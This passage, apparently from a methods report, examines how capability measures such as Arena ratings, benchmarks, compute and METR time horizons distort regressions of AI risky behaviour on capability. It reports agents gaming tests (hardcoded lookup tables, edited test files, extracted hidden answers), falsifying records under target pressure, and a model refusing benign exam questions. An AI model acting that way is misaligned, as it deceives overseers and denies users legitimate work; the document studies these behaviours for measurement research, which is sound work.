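Willingness to answer is harder to assess. The Chinese news report *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (凤凰网科技, 2026) describes a safety ranking of 15 open-weight models that Arena released on 3 December 2026. Arena selected 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations and gave each one to every model five times, in an environment cut off from the internet. Compliance ranged from 3.6% of runs for Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax's M3.1 Flash. If models that rarely refuse also win more votes, willingness to answer would raise both compliance rates and Arena ratings, which should add some upward slope to a plot of one against the other. Dangerous requests are probably too rare to affect the ratings much directly, but a general readiness to answer would also show up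 in ordinary conversations.

The objection is weaker for behaviours with no obvious appeal to voters. A model's tendency to sabotage code or copy itself to another server seems unlikely to win it votes in a chat window.

### Style control and its limits

The platform uses style control to address part of this objection. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang introduced the method in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* because they wanted to know why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low. LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the platform, applied it to answer length and the number of headers, bold passages and list items.

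The method adds the differences in these features to the logistic regression. If voters choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time, the Elo formula makes the extra length worth 35 points. A model that always writes the longer answer would then have an ordinary rating 35 points too high, and the style-controlled regression assigns those points to length. The ranking changed when Li and colleagues made this adjustment. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the method to emojis and to how positive or negative an answer sounds.

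Style control adjusts only for what the chosen features measure. An answer can flatter a user's mistaken opinion in two plain sentences, and none of the original four features would measure that flattery. In the four-model example, the false slope would disappear only if agreeableness happened to be correlated with length or formatting.

The adjustment can also remove real differences in quality. Some answers are longer because they are more complete, and a clear layout can be a sign of clear thinking. Arena acknowledges that its analysis is observational and that a positive tone, for example, may accompany better answers for other reasons. Controlling for tone would then remove some of that quality.

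Since July 2026, users of the leaderboard have been able to mix factual accuracy into the ratings, with a default weight of 25%. The accuracy component penalises false claims in answers that contain checkable claims, and never penalises a model for making no checkable claims. This should reduce the reward for confident errors. But the blended ratings would be a poor choice for a study of hallucination, because the horizontal axis would then partly measure hallucination too, and any downward slope would be partly a result of how the ratings were constructed.

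An analyst can at least run the regression twice, once with ordinary ratings and once with style-controlled ratings. If the slope changes a lot, style is affecting the result. Even if it doesn't, agreeableness and willingness to answer may still be affecting the result.

### Private testing

Developers can also raise their ratings by choosing which versions of a model to publish scores for. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million votes on 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025, and found that some companies tested many private versions of a model before publishing the score of one. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

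Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the versions are identical, because the highest score is usually a lucky one. To show this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. In a second test, two different versions of Aya Vision 32B received 1,059 and 1,097.

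Arena replied, correctly, that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals. Each interval extended about 20 points either way, so a gap of 17 is ordinary noise. The two sides also disagreed about how large the inflation can get. One passage in Singh and colleagues' paper reports simulated inflation of about 50 points for 20 versions, and another reports about 100 points for 10 versions. Arena objected that these figures depend on how much variation in scores the researchers assumed. It estimated the inflation at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive.

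Arena's argument is convincing about luck, but new votes don't remove the effect of choosing among versions that really differ. If a company releases the version voters like most, its rating will stay high. Arena regards this as helping developers find their best model, but it is a lasting bias in a measure of capability, because the most popular of 27 versions may not be the most capable.

Training on Arena data raises a similar problem. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the platform's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received under a third. They also trained versions of a model with between zero and 70% Arena data. Across that range, the win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of prompts in the Arena style, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and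 uses a language model as its judge, so the gain on the live site could be different. Still, the experiment suggests that a developer can raise a model's score on this kind of test without improving it much elsewhere.

Inflating ratings by 10 or 20 points hardly changes the slope in a panel whose ratings span several hundred. It matters much more for comparing developers, since the companies that test the most versions and receive the most data gain the most. The regression would then predict their models' behaviour from a higher capability level than those models have reached.

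### The ratings in 2026

Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows private testing of several versions of a model. A model needs at least 1,000 votes before it appears on the leaderboard. If Arena collected those votes before the model's release, it labels the score preliminary until it has collected enough new ones. Analysts should either leave out preliminary scores or run the regression both with and without them.

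Arena has also changed how it calculates the ratings. Since July 2025 it has given less weight to votes on models that appear often, so that these models don't dominate the fit. It also discards many repeated prompts and conversations in which a user tries to make a model reveal its name. In May 2026 it began to count votes from ordinary one-model chats that it had turned into comparisons. These votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model the user had been talking to, so Arena added a term to the regression for each bias.

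Regressions that include older models need a check on whether dropping retired models changes the slope. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models they studied. A retired model collects no new votes, so its position relative to current models depends on a chain of comparisons made at different times and on different prompts. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models, so analysts can identify which ones to drop.

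For a panel of leading models, the Expert leaderboard may be a better choice than the overall one. Arena introduced it in November 2025 using the most demanding 5.5% of prompts, where more capable models have more room to show an advantage. However, it has fewer votes, so its intervals are wider. Other rankings on the site are not substitutes for the text ratings. Agent Arena scores how models carry out tasks with tools, and AutoEvals, which Arena's *Product Changelog* dates to July 2026, replaces voters with models trained to predict their preferences.

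The rating also has to come from the same version of the model, at the same settings, as the safety test result. The leaderboard has listed Claude Opus 5 separately at its "high" and "max" settings, and the Arena-Rank example includes an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick. Pairing that version's rating with the released model's behaviour would combine two different models in one data point.

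## Knowledge and reasoning benchmarks

Exam-style benchmarks avoid the problem of voters' tastes, because every question has a reference answer. Models usually get one attempt at each.

| Benchmark | Questions | Subject matter | Answer format | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 57 subjects, from school mathematics to law | 4 options | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro | about 12,000 | 14 broad fields, with more multi-step problems | up to 10 options | about 10% |
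| GPQA Diamond | 198 | graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics | 4 options | 25% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) | 2,500 | specialist questions from across academia, some with images | mostly short written answers | a few per cent |

On the multiple-choice tests, a script finds the chosen letter in the model's reply and compares it with the answer key. HLE answers can be worded in many ways, so a second language model judges whether the reply matches the reference answer. GPQA Diamond consists of questions that experts in the field got right and most skilled outsiders got wrong, even with web access.

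Most of these tests are now too easy for the best models. Leading models had passed 90% on MMLU by the end of 2025. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond in tests by the evaluation company Vals AI, and placed only second. In September 2026 the independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from its Intelligence Index because the test was saturated. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond and the full HLE as legacy tests, though the index still uses a 1,000-question version of HLE.

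HLE separates leading models better. In June 2026, developer-reported scores without tools ranged from 41.4% for GPT-5.5 to 59.0% for Claude Mythos 5 in a table by R&D World (2026). Claude Fable 5.1 later reached 60.9% without tools and 65.0% with them, according to Anthropic figures that the software company Vellum republished.

### What a single test offers and what it misses

A single benchmark costs little to run and its questions are public, so an analyst can test every model in the panel under one protocol. Scores copied from different sources may not be comparable. Anthropic reported 57.8% for Fable 5 on HLE without tools, while Artificial Analysis measured 53%. A panel that mixed the two sources could show differences of several points between equally capable models.

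Exams don't test planning or tool use. They also don't test persistence, because each question ends after one answer. Knowledge scores can be a poor guide to other abilities. In Krakauer's data, MMLU-Pro scores have almost no correlation (0.04) with scores on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, although few models had scores on both. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

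Giving models tools during an exam doesn't fill this gap. With tools, Fable 5.1's lead over Claude Opus 5 on HLE shrank from 4.3 points to 1.4, possibly because tools let a weaker model look up facts that a stronger one can supply without them. An analyst can use either version of the test, as long as every model takes the same one.

### When a model refuses the exam

Safeguards can greatly lower a model's score without changing what it knows. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* reports that the model often refused questions, especially about biology and computer security, so Vals AI passed the refused questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The GPQA Diamond score was 93.18% with this fallback and 55.56% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures.

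Neither figure is a good measure of Fable 5's capability. The lower one counts refusals as if the model did not know the answers. The higher one includes about 75 correct answers, out of roughly 185, that came from Opus 4.8. The problem is smaller on broader sets of tests. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis recorded the fallback in about 8% of tasks across its index.

Counting refusals as failures can also distort the slope. Strict safeguards would lower both a model's measured capability and its rate of harmful compliance. The safest models would then look less capable than they are, which would make risk appear to rise with capability. For Fable 5, using a score from Mythos 5 would partly correct this. The two models have the same weights, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so its score would be a better estimate of what Fable 5 can do.

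### Saturation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to its apparent ceiling. They turn this into an index using the best and fifth-best scores:

R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap between the two models is small compared with the noise. Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more, which the researchers class as high or very high saturation.

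The finding that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues estimate noise. To stop very large tests from dominating, they replace the number of questions with its square root, so GPQA Diamond's 198 questions count as about 14. If the best model scored 95% and the fifth-best 92%, the index would be 0.90, at the threshold for very high saturation. With all 198 questions counted, it would be 0.23, which is low. When Akhtar and colleagues counted every question in all 60 benchmarks, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, but the ranking from most to least saturated hardly changed. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the number of benchmarks classed as saturated.

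GPQA Diamond is too imprecise to separate leading models with similar scores. Even by the ordinary calculation, a score of 93% has a 95% confidence interval of about 3.6 points either way, so a gap of 4 points between two models could be due to chance. MMLU has so many questions that its interval at the same score is only about 0.4 points either way, but that precision doesn't help much if the questions leading models still miss are mostly ambiguous or have wrong answer keys.

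When a benchmark saturates, the newest models cluster near the maximum score. Their ranking may then reflect noise more than capability, and the older models largely determine the regression slope.

A benchmark can also be too hard to separate models. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle environment and leading AI models scored under 1%, so it was useless at the time as a capability axis for those models. A benchmark can go from too hard to nearly too easy within months. Vals AI reported that Fable 5 scored 90.35% on Vibe Code Bench, a coding benchmark on which no model had scored above 20% six months earlier. The test could still separate leading models, since Fable 5 was more than 20 points ahead of the best model from any other developer, but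 a score that high leaves little room to measure improvement in its successors.

### Why percentages bend a straight line

Moving from 50% to 55% and moving from 90% to 95% both add 5 points, but the second step halves the number of errors. The logit transform takes account of this by using the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

An increase from 50% to 55% is 0.20 logits, and an increase from 90% to 95% is 0.75 logits, almost four times as much.

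The choice of scale matters because a relationship that is a straight line when capability is plotted in logits becomes a curve when capability is plotted in percentages. In this invented example, risky behaviour falls by 10 percentage points for every logit of capability.

| Capability in logits | Benchmark score | Risky behaviour rate | Fall in rate per extra benchmark point |
|---|---|---|---|
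| 0 | 50.0% | 50% | – |
| 1 | 73.1% | 40% | 0.4 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 30% | 0.7 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 20% | 1.4 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 10% | 3.4 |

When the rate of risky behaviour is plotted against the percentage score, it seems to fall sharply as models approach full marks, although nothing special happens there. A straight line fitted to these percentages forecasts badly despite a correlation of −0.95. The next model in the series, at 5 logits, would score 99.3% and have a risky behaviour rate of zero, but the line predicts about 16%, and its prediction for a perfect score is not much lower.

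*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) relates jailbreak success to the difference between two models' logit-transformed MMLU-Pro scores.

Logits have their own difficulty near the ceiling, because the true ceiling may be below 100%. If 6% of the answer keys are wrong, a perfect model will score about 94%. An analyst can correct for this, and for guessing, by rescaling the score before taking the logit:

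adjusted score = (score − guessing score) / (ceiling − guessing score)

The result is very sensitive to the ceiling. On a four-option test, a rise from 90% to 93% equals 0.40 logits if the ceiling is 100% and 1.43 if it is 94%. Krakauer estimated ceilings of 94% for MMLU and 92% for GPQA Diamond by fitting S-shaped curves to the best scores up to December 2025. Fable 5, with its fallback model, has already scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, above the estimated ceiling. Estimates like these are too uncertain to establish which of two leading models is ahead.

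The logit transform also magnifies noise. On GPQA Diamond, the confidence interval around a score of 93% is about twice as wide in logits as the interval around 50%. The wider interval accurately reflects how little information the test provides about strong models, and changing the scale can't add more.

Stricter scoring can add some spread between top models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy. The top five models scored between 96% and 98% on single attempts. When they had to succeed every time across repeated attempts and closely related prompts, their scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. The spread grew from 2 points to about 12, but only from 0.71 to 1.08 in logits, so much of the apparent improvement comes from scores moving away from the ceiling.

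### Contamination and targeted training

A benchmark is contaminated for a particular model if the training data included its questions or close variants of them. Suppose a model can answer 70% of unfamiliar questions and has memorised the answers to a random fifth of the test. It will get all of the memorised fifth right and 70% of the rest, for a total of 76%. Its score is 6 points higher, but it is no more capable. If the regression line falls by half a percentage point per benchmark point, the predicted rate of risky behaviour drops by 3 percentage points, and the model looks 3 points worse relative to the prediction than it should.

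Outsiders can rarely inspect the training data, so they look for indirect signs that a model has seen the test. Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, set up a relay between copies of the same model. In the baseline condition, one copy passed on a multiple-choice question as fully as it could, and another answered from that message alone. In the noisy conditions, one or more copies each deleted part of the question, reworded it and added irrelevant material before the last copy answered. The researchers found that many models sometimes did better with the damaged questions, which should have been harder. They suggest that the combined fragments prompted the models to recall the test.

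This is weak evidence of contamination. The audit used only 100 questions, and several rewordings may help a model by making the question clearer. Comparing several damaged messages with an equal number of faithful ones would be a better test. Still, the size of the effect varied between models, so if memory explains it, contamination would shift some models along the axis more than others.

Akhtar and colleagues recount a similar finding in coding. OpenAI found that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, increasingly reflected whether a model had trained on the code repositories behind the test. A model with web access can also find answers during the test. The summary *Humanity's Last Exam* reports that when Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on HLE with tools, it blocked websites known to discuss the questions. Another model then read the transcripts for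 looked-up answers, and confirmed cases counted as wrong.

Targeted training can raise a benchmark score without any leaked questions. A developer can train a model on thousands of graduate-level chemistry problems and raise its GPQA score by making it better at chemistry. That improvement is real but narrow, and it may not make the model any better at planning or using tools. There are no good measurements of how much targeted training inflates scores on the four exams. The closest evidence is the experiment by Singh and colleagues in which training on Arena data greatly raised ArenaHard scores but did little for other tasks.

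New questions can help distinguish memorisation from targeted training. A model that has memorised the old questions should score lower on new ones of the same kind and difficulty, while a model that has had targeted training should score equally well on them but show no matching gain in other subjects.

Keeping questions private protects against memorisation but not against targeted training. Artificial Analysis doubled the weight of private tests in its index to 40% in September 2026, and the private tests in version 5.0 have a combined weight of 60%. Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones. But their sample had only four private benchmarks, and a test can also saturate because models have mastered the skills it measures.

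### SpecBench and the meaning of a downward slope

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses MMLU as the horizontal axis in its study of reward hacking, which is scoring well on a measure of success without doing what the user wanted. In the study, AI agents wrote 30 complete programs, ranging from a reader for a simple data format (about 1,500 lines of code) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines).

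For each program, the agent received a written specification and a set of visible tests, which it could run as often as it liked while it worked. These tests mostly checked one feature at a time. The researchers then ran held-out tests that the agent had never seen, which combined the features. In the database task, for example, the visible tests checked joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a held-out test might require both in one query. The specification already called for everything in the held-out tests, so a correct program should pass both sets. The researchers define the reward hacking gap as

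gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

Across about eight models, those with higher MMLU scores had smaller gaps, though even the strongest had some gap. This trend largely reflects the better coding skill of models with higher MMLU scores, and it doesn't show that they cheat less. Nearly all the models passed almost every visible test, so the first term in the formula was roughly constant, and the differences in the gap came almost entirely from the held-out tests. A weaker programmer will do worse on those tests whether or not it cheats.

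When Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs, they found that deliberate exploits were rare. The most striking was a supposed compiler (a real one translates source code into instructions a computer can run). The agent had worked out the correct outputs for the visible tests in advance and stored them in a 2,900-line lookup table, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, but the automated search chose the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

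Far more often, an agent built features that worked separately but failed when combined. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. The researchers say this was not deliberate reward hacking, yet it contributed a 65-point gap. Weaker models produced more such programs.

They also added tests of combined features to the visible set. If agents were neglecting those combinations only because nobody tested them, the gap should have shrunk. It fell from 35 points to 9 in the database task. But it grew by 25 points in the compiler task and barely changed in several others, which suggests that the agents found the work too hard.

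A compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote earlier under human supervision shows the ambiguity more clearly. Its developers used a different set of tests, and it was never part of SpecBench. It still had a gap of 14.5 points, almost entirely because it accepted invalid programs. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking against the original tests, but an honest programmer could easily overlook a requirement that no test covered. The gap can also be misleadingly small, because a program that doesn't work at all fails both sets of tests and has a gap of zero.

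The average gap could even shrink while cheating increased. Suppose a weak model cheats on 2% of tasks and a strong one on 10%, and each exploit produces a gap of 97 points. If the gap on the remaining tasks averages 30 points for the weak model and 10 for the strong one, the overall averages are about 31 and 19 points, so the strong model appears much better behaved even though it cheats five times as often.

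SpecBench is good evidence that passing visible tests overstates the quality of an agent's code, more so for weaker models, but it is poor evidence about whether weaker models are more inclined to cheat. To test that, the regression's outcome should be the share of programs that contain a deliberate exploit, which the researchers' inspection of the code already begins to measure. The predictors should include a separate test of coding skill, since two models with the same MMLU score may differ in how often they can complete the task without cheating.

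## Training compute, time horizons and success on the same task

Some measures of capability don't use exam questions. Training compute is the amount of computation used to train a model. A time horizon describes how long a task the model can finish. An analyst can also use the model's success rate on the same test that gives it a chance to misbehave. This rate reflects exactly the skills the test requires, but the misbehaviour can distort it.

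### Compute and model size

The usual estimate of training compute, which Ren and colleagues also used, is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a model takes about 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the model uses about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, and training uses about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Compute varies so widely between models that analysts plot its base-10 logarithm, so the slope is the change in risky behaviour for each tenfold increase in compute.

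Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, N should count only the parameters used per token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has nearly six times as many parameters as gpt-oss-20b but uses only about 1.4 times as many per token, so the two models are much further apart on an axis of total size than on one of compute per token.

Flattering voters or cheating on a test can't raise a model's training compute, which is a great advantage of the measure. But most leading developers keep parameter counts and the amount of training text secret for commercial reasons, so outsiders have to guess the compute. If an analyst leaves out models with unknown compute, the panel will consist mostly of open models, which behaved worse on average in Petrova and Burden's data.

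The formula also covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions, solve problems and behave safely, and this later training can greatly change both capability and risky behaviour. The formula doesn't count the computation a model uses while answering either. The same model can score higher when it has more time to reason, although its training compute hasn't changed.

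Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, avoided the problem of undisclosed compute figures by training 255 small models themselves. They used one basic design, three collections of text and between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ operations of training compute. They only pretrained the models, so differences between companies' safety training can't explain the results. They measured risk by the probability each model assigned to the risky answers to Anthropic's questions about advanced AI risks.

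As compute increased, answers that favoured self-improvement, gaining influence or self-replication became more likely, while those that favoured scheming or incorrigibility (resisting correction) mostly stayed level or became less likely. The table gives the change in percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute.

| Training text | Scheming | Incorrigibility |
|---|---|---|
| CommonPile (openly licensed text) | +0.00 | −0.03 |
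| DCLM Baseline (filtered web pages) | −0.06 | −0.29 |
| Nemotron-CC (web pages and synthetic rewrites) | +0.02 | −0.39 |

Held and colleagues also compared the risks with one another. Their relative scaling law models the ratio between two error measures as

ratio = γ × F^Δβ

where F is compute, γ sets the initial gap and Δβ determines how the gap changes. If Δβ is zero, the ratio stays the same however much compute grows. The advantage of a ratio is that a general tendency to agree with any statement would affect both risks and largely cancel out. With self-improvement as the baseline, scheming and incorrigibility became relatively less likely in all three collections, while influence and self-replication roughly kept pace.

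These results show that different risks can have different slopes even when only compute changes. But they are weak evidence about leading models, because the largest compute budget was about one sixty-thousandth of that in the 70-billion-parameter example, and because a model that prefers a scheming answer to a question may not scheme when doing a task.

### Larger models in the same family

Comparing large and small models from one developer is less controlled than training new ones, but it includes the effects of later training. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) made two such comparisons in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*. Their benchmark, ODCV-Bench, puts AI agents under pressure to meet a performance target. In one scenario, the agent has to invite at least 50 eligible patients to join a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 patients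 in the database qualify. It can report the shortfall or falsify the other patients' laboratory results.

Each of the 40 scenarios has two versions of the instructions, which makes 80 runs per model. A panel of AI judges decided whether the agent had intentionally broken an ethical, legal or safety constraint.

| Family | Violation rate, smaller model | Violation rate, larger model | Runs that became unsafe | Runs that became safe |
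|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, 20B to 120B | 28.8% | 36.2% | 10 | 4 |
| Qwen3.6, 27B to Max-Preview | 43.8% | 28.8% | 1 | 13 |

The two families moved in opposite directions, but the evidence is much stronger for Qwen3.6. If size made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 4 would happen by chance about 18% of the time, compared with about 0.2% for 13 to 1. Both probabilities are slightly too low because the calculation assumes that the two versions of each scenario are independent. It's also uncertain how much of the Qwen3.6 improvement comes from size. The researchers say only that Max-Preview, a proprietary model, is much larger, and its training may have differed in other ways.

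The transcripts suggest that greater ability could make risky behaviour more or less likely, because a more capable model may be better both at finding loopholes and at identifying reasons not to use them. In a school assessment task that demanded a pass rate of 85%, gpt-oss-20b ran the grading program, got 71% and stopped. The larger gpt-oss model read the program's code, found that it could change the pass mark, and tried new values until every student passed. In a medical task, the smaller Qwen3.6 model left out an abdominal scan to stay within a cost target. Max-Preview ordered the scan because the patient might need surgery, even though this gave it a poor cost score.

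Newer models weren't reliably safer either. Of nine models compared with their predecessors, five had a lower violation rate and four had a higher one. Only two changes were clearly larger than the sampling noise, and both were increases, of 22.8 percentage points from Grok 4.1 to 4.20 and 14.9 from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5.

### Size, reasoning time and incoherence

*The Hot Mess of AI* calls model size an "imperfect proxy for intelligence". It studies whether models fail consistently or erratically, using the decomposition

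error = bias² + variance

Incoherence is variance divided by total error, where variance is the part of the error that changes from one attempt to the next and bias is the part that stays the same. It is 0 for a model that gives the same wrong answer every time and 1 for a model whose errors have no consistent direction.

The researchers tested Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters on MMLU, with 30 attempts at each question. They grouped the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them, as a rough guide to difficulty. As models got larger, incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, although the latter trend was noisy. Total error fell in both cases. A regression of incoherence on model size could therefore slope up or down, depending on which questions the analyst chose.

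Reasoning time is even harder to use as a capability axis. When a model happened to reason for longer than usual about a question, its errors were much more incoherent. But larger reasoning budgets slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Long reasoning can be a sign that a model is having difficulty with the question, whereas a larger budget gives it more opportunity to correct its errors. An analyst studying the effect of reasoning time should therefore set the budget rather than rely on natural variation in reasoning length.

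The same paper also measures intelligence through people's opinions. One group ranked AI models, animals, well-known people and organisations by intelligence, and a separate group ranked them by incoherence. The entities that seemed more intelligent also seemed more incoherent. Because the groups were separate, no one person's theory could link the two rankings, but both groups may share stereotypes. This survey is much weaker evidence about AI than the experiments.

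### Time horizons

METR introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). To measure it, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to the model and fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

P(success) = σ(a(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, h is the model's horizon and a sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. The formula has the same form as the basic item-response model, with log h as ability and log t as difficulty. But human working time sets the difficulty of each task, so the scale doesn't depend on which other AI models are in the panel.

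A model with a ten-hour horizon may take only minutes on a task that would take a person ten hours, and it will fail at some much shorter tasks.

METR's original chart showed the time horizons of leading models doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). With growth this fast, it makes sense to plot the logarithm of the horizon, so that the slope is the change in risky behaviour per doubling. If the axis were in hours, the few newest models would largely determine the line. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adding tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended tasks. They found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

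Time horizons suit studies of agents that cheat or sabotage code, because they measure the ability to carry out long technical tasks. They are less suitable for behaviours that depend on judgement. Newsroom America reports that for the November update, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

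The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that a systematic error in those times, as large as the typical difference between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A ten-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours. This matters a lot for judging whether AI can do a full day's work, but less in a regression, because multiplying every horizon by 2.3 moves the points sideways on a logarithmic axis and leaves the slope unchanged.

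An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, if METR's best human testers took the hardest tasks, those tasks would appear shorter than they are for a typical skilled person, and the horizons of the strongest models would be underestimated. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR.

### When cheating corrupts the measurement

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but couldn't get a reliable estimate because the model cheated so often. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public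 model it had tested with its standard agent software.

The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | – |

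The lowest estimate would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. The highest is more than four and a half doublings above the lowest, or about 18 months of progress if horizons double every four months. METR doesn't consider any of the three robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend that Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models.

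None of the scoring rules is neutral. Suppose two models could each solve 60 out of 100 tasks honestly. The first never cheats. The second cheats on 20 tasks, of which it could have solved 10. The first model scores 60 under either rule, while the second scores 50 if cheating counts as failure and 70 if it counts as success. A regression of cheating on these scores therefore slopes downwards when cheating counts as failure and upwards when it counts as success, although the models have the same ability.

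Leaving out the attempts that involve cheating gives the second model 50 successes out of 80, or 62.5%, which is close to the true rate in this example. This method works less well when models cheat mainly on hard tasks, because those are the tasks that distinguish strong models. After removing Sol's cheating, METR had no data left for several of its most informative long tasks.

The risky behaviour is then part of the capability measure, which can distort a study of any behaviour that tends to accompany cheating, such as lying about completed work. An analyst can check for this by calculating the horizon under all three rules. If the slope changes sign between rules, it's better to use a measure that the model had less opportunity to cheat on.

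### Mechanical coupling

The problem is more direct when one test supplies both axes. The slope may then follow from the scoring, a problem called mechanical coupling. If cheating counts as success, models that cheat more will automatically look more capable. The opposite can happen if models cheat only when they get stuck, because a model that solves a problem honestly has no reason to cheat on it. In that case

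cheating rate = (1 − s) × c

where s is the share of problems the model solves honestly and c is the share of the remaining problems on which it cheats. Suppose every model has the same c, 10%. A model that solves 40% of the problems has a cheating rate of 6%, and one that solves 80% has a rate of 2%. The line slopes downwards even though the stronger model is just as likely to cheat when it gets stuck.

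In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) plot reward hacking against the share of problems solved on the same benchmark. They gave coding agents 154 hard problems from programming contests. Each agent could read and edit the file of test cases, so it could easily copy the expected answers into its program or change the tests. They looked for cheating with an AI judge and a check for edits to the test files.

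Among Anthropic's reasoning models, those that solved more problems cheated less. Across all ten models, cheating showed no significant trend over time. Gabor and colleagues acknowledge that, as models improve, reward hacking may move to harder problems than those in a fixed benchmark rather than decline.

Their separate results for two commercial coding agents show how much the denominator can matter. On 145 problems with fair tests, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4 copied in test answers three times and OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5 did so once, so Claude Code's cheating rate across all the problems was three times as high. But Claude Code didn't solve 84 of the problems honestly, compared with only 33 for Codex. On those problems, their cheating rates were nearly equal, at 3.6% and 3.0%, though both rates are very uncertain with so few cases.

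Coupling doesn't fully explain the difference between the two agents, because Claude Code was also much more likely to submit a shortcut when it had no full solution. It submitted 30 heuristic solutions, which handle some inputs without solving the general problem, while Codex submitted one. If these count as misbehaviour, the rates on problems without an honest solution are 39% for Claude Code and 6% for Codex.

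Another way to reduce coupling is to use problems where skill doesn't remove the temptation to cheat. EvilGenie includes nine ambiguous problems whose tests reject some valid answers or contradict the instructions. On these, Codex copied test answers into its solutions four times and Claude Code three times, so Codex, which was better at solving fair problems, no longer cheated less. Nine problems are too few to rank the agents, though. It's also less clear what counts as cheating when tests are wrong, since an agent that corrects a faulty test may be doing what the user wants.

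### Measuring capability in a separate run

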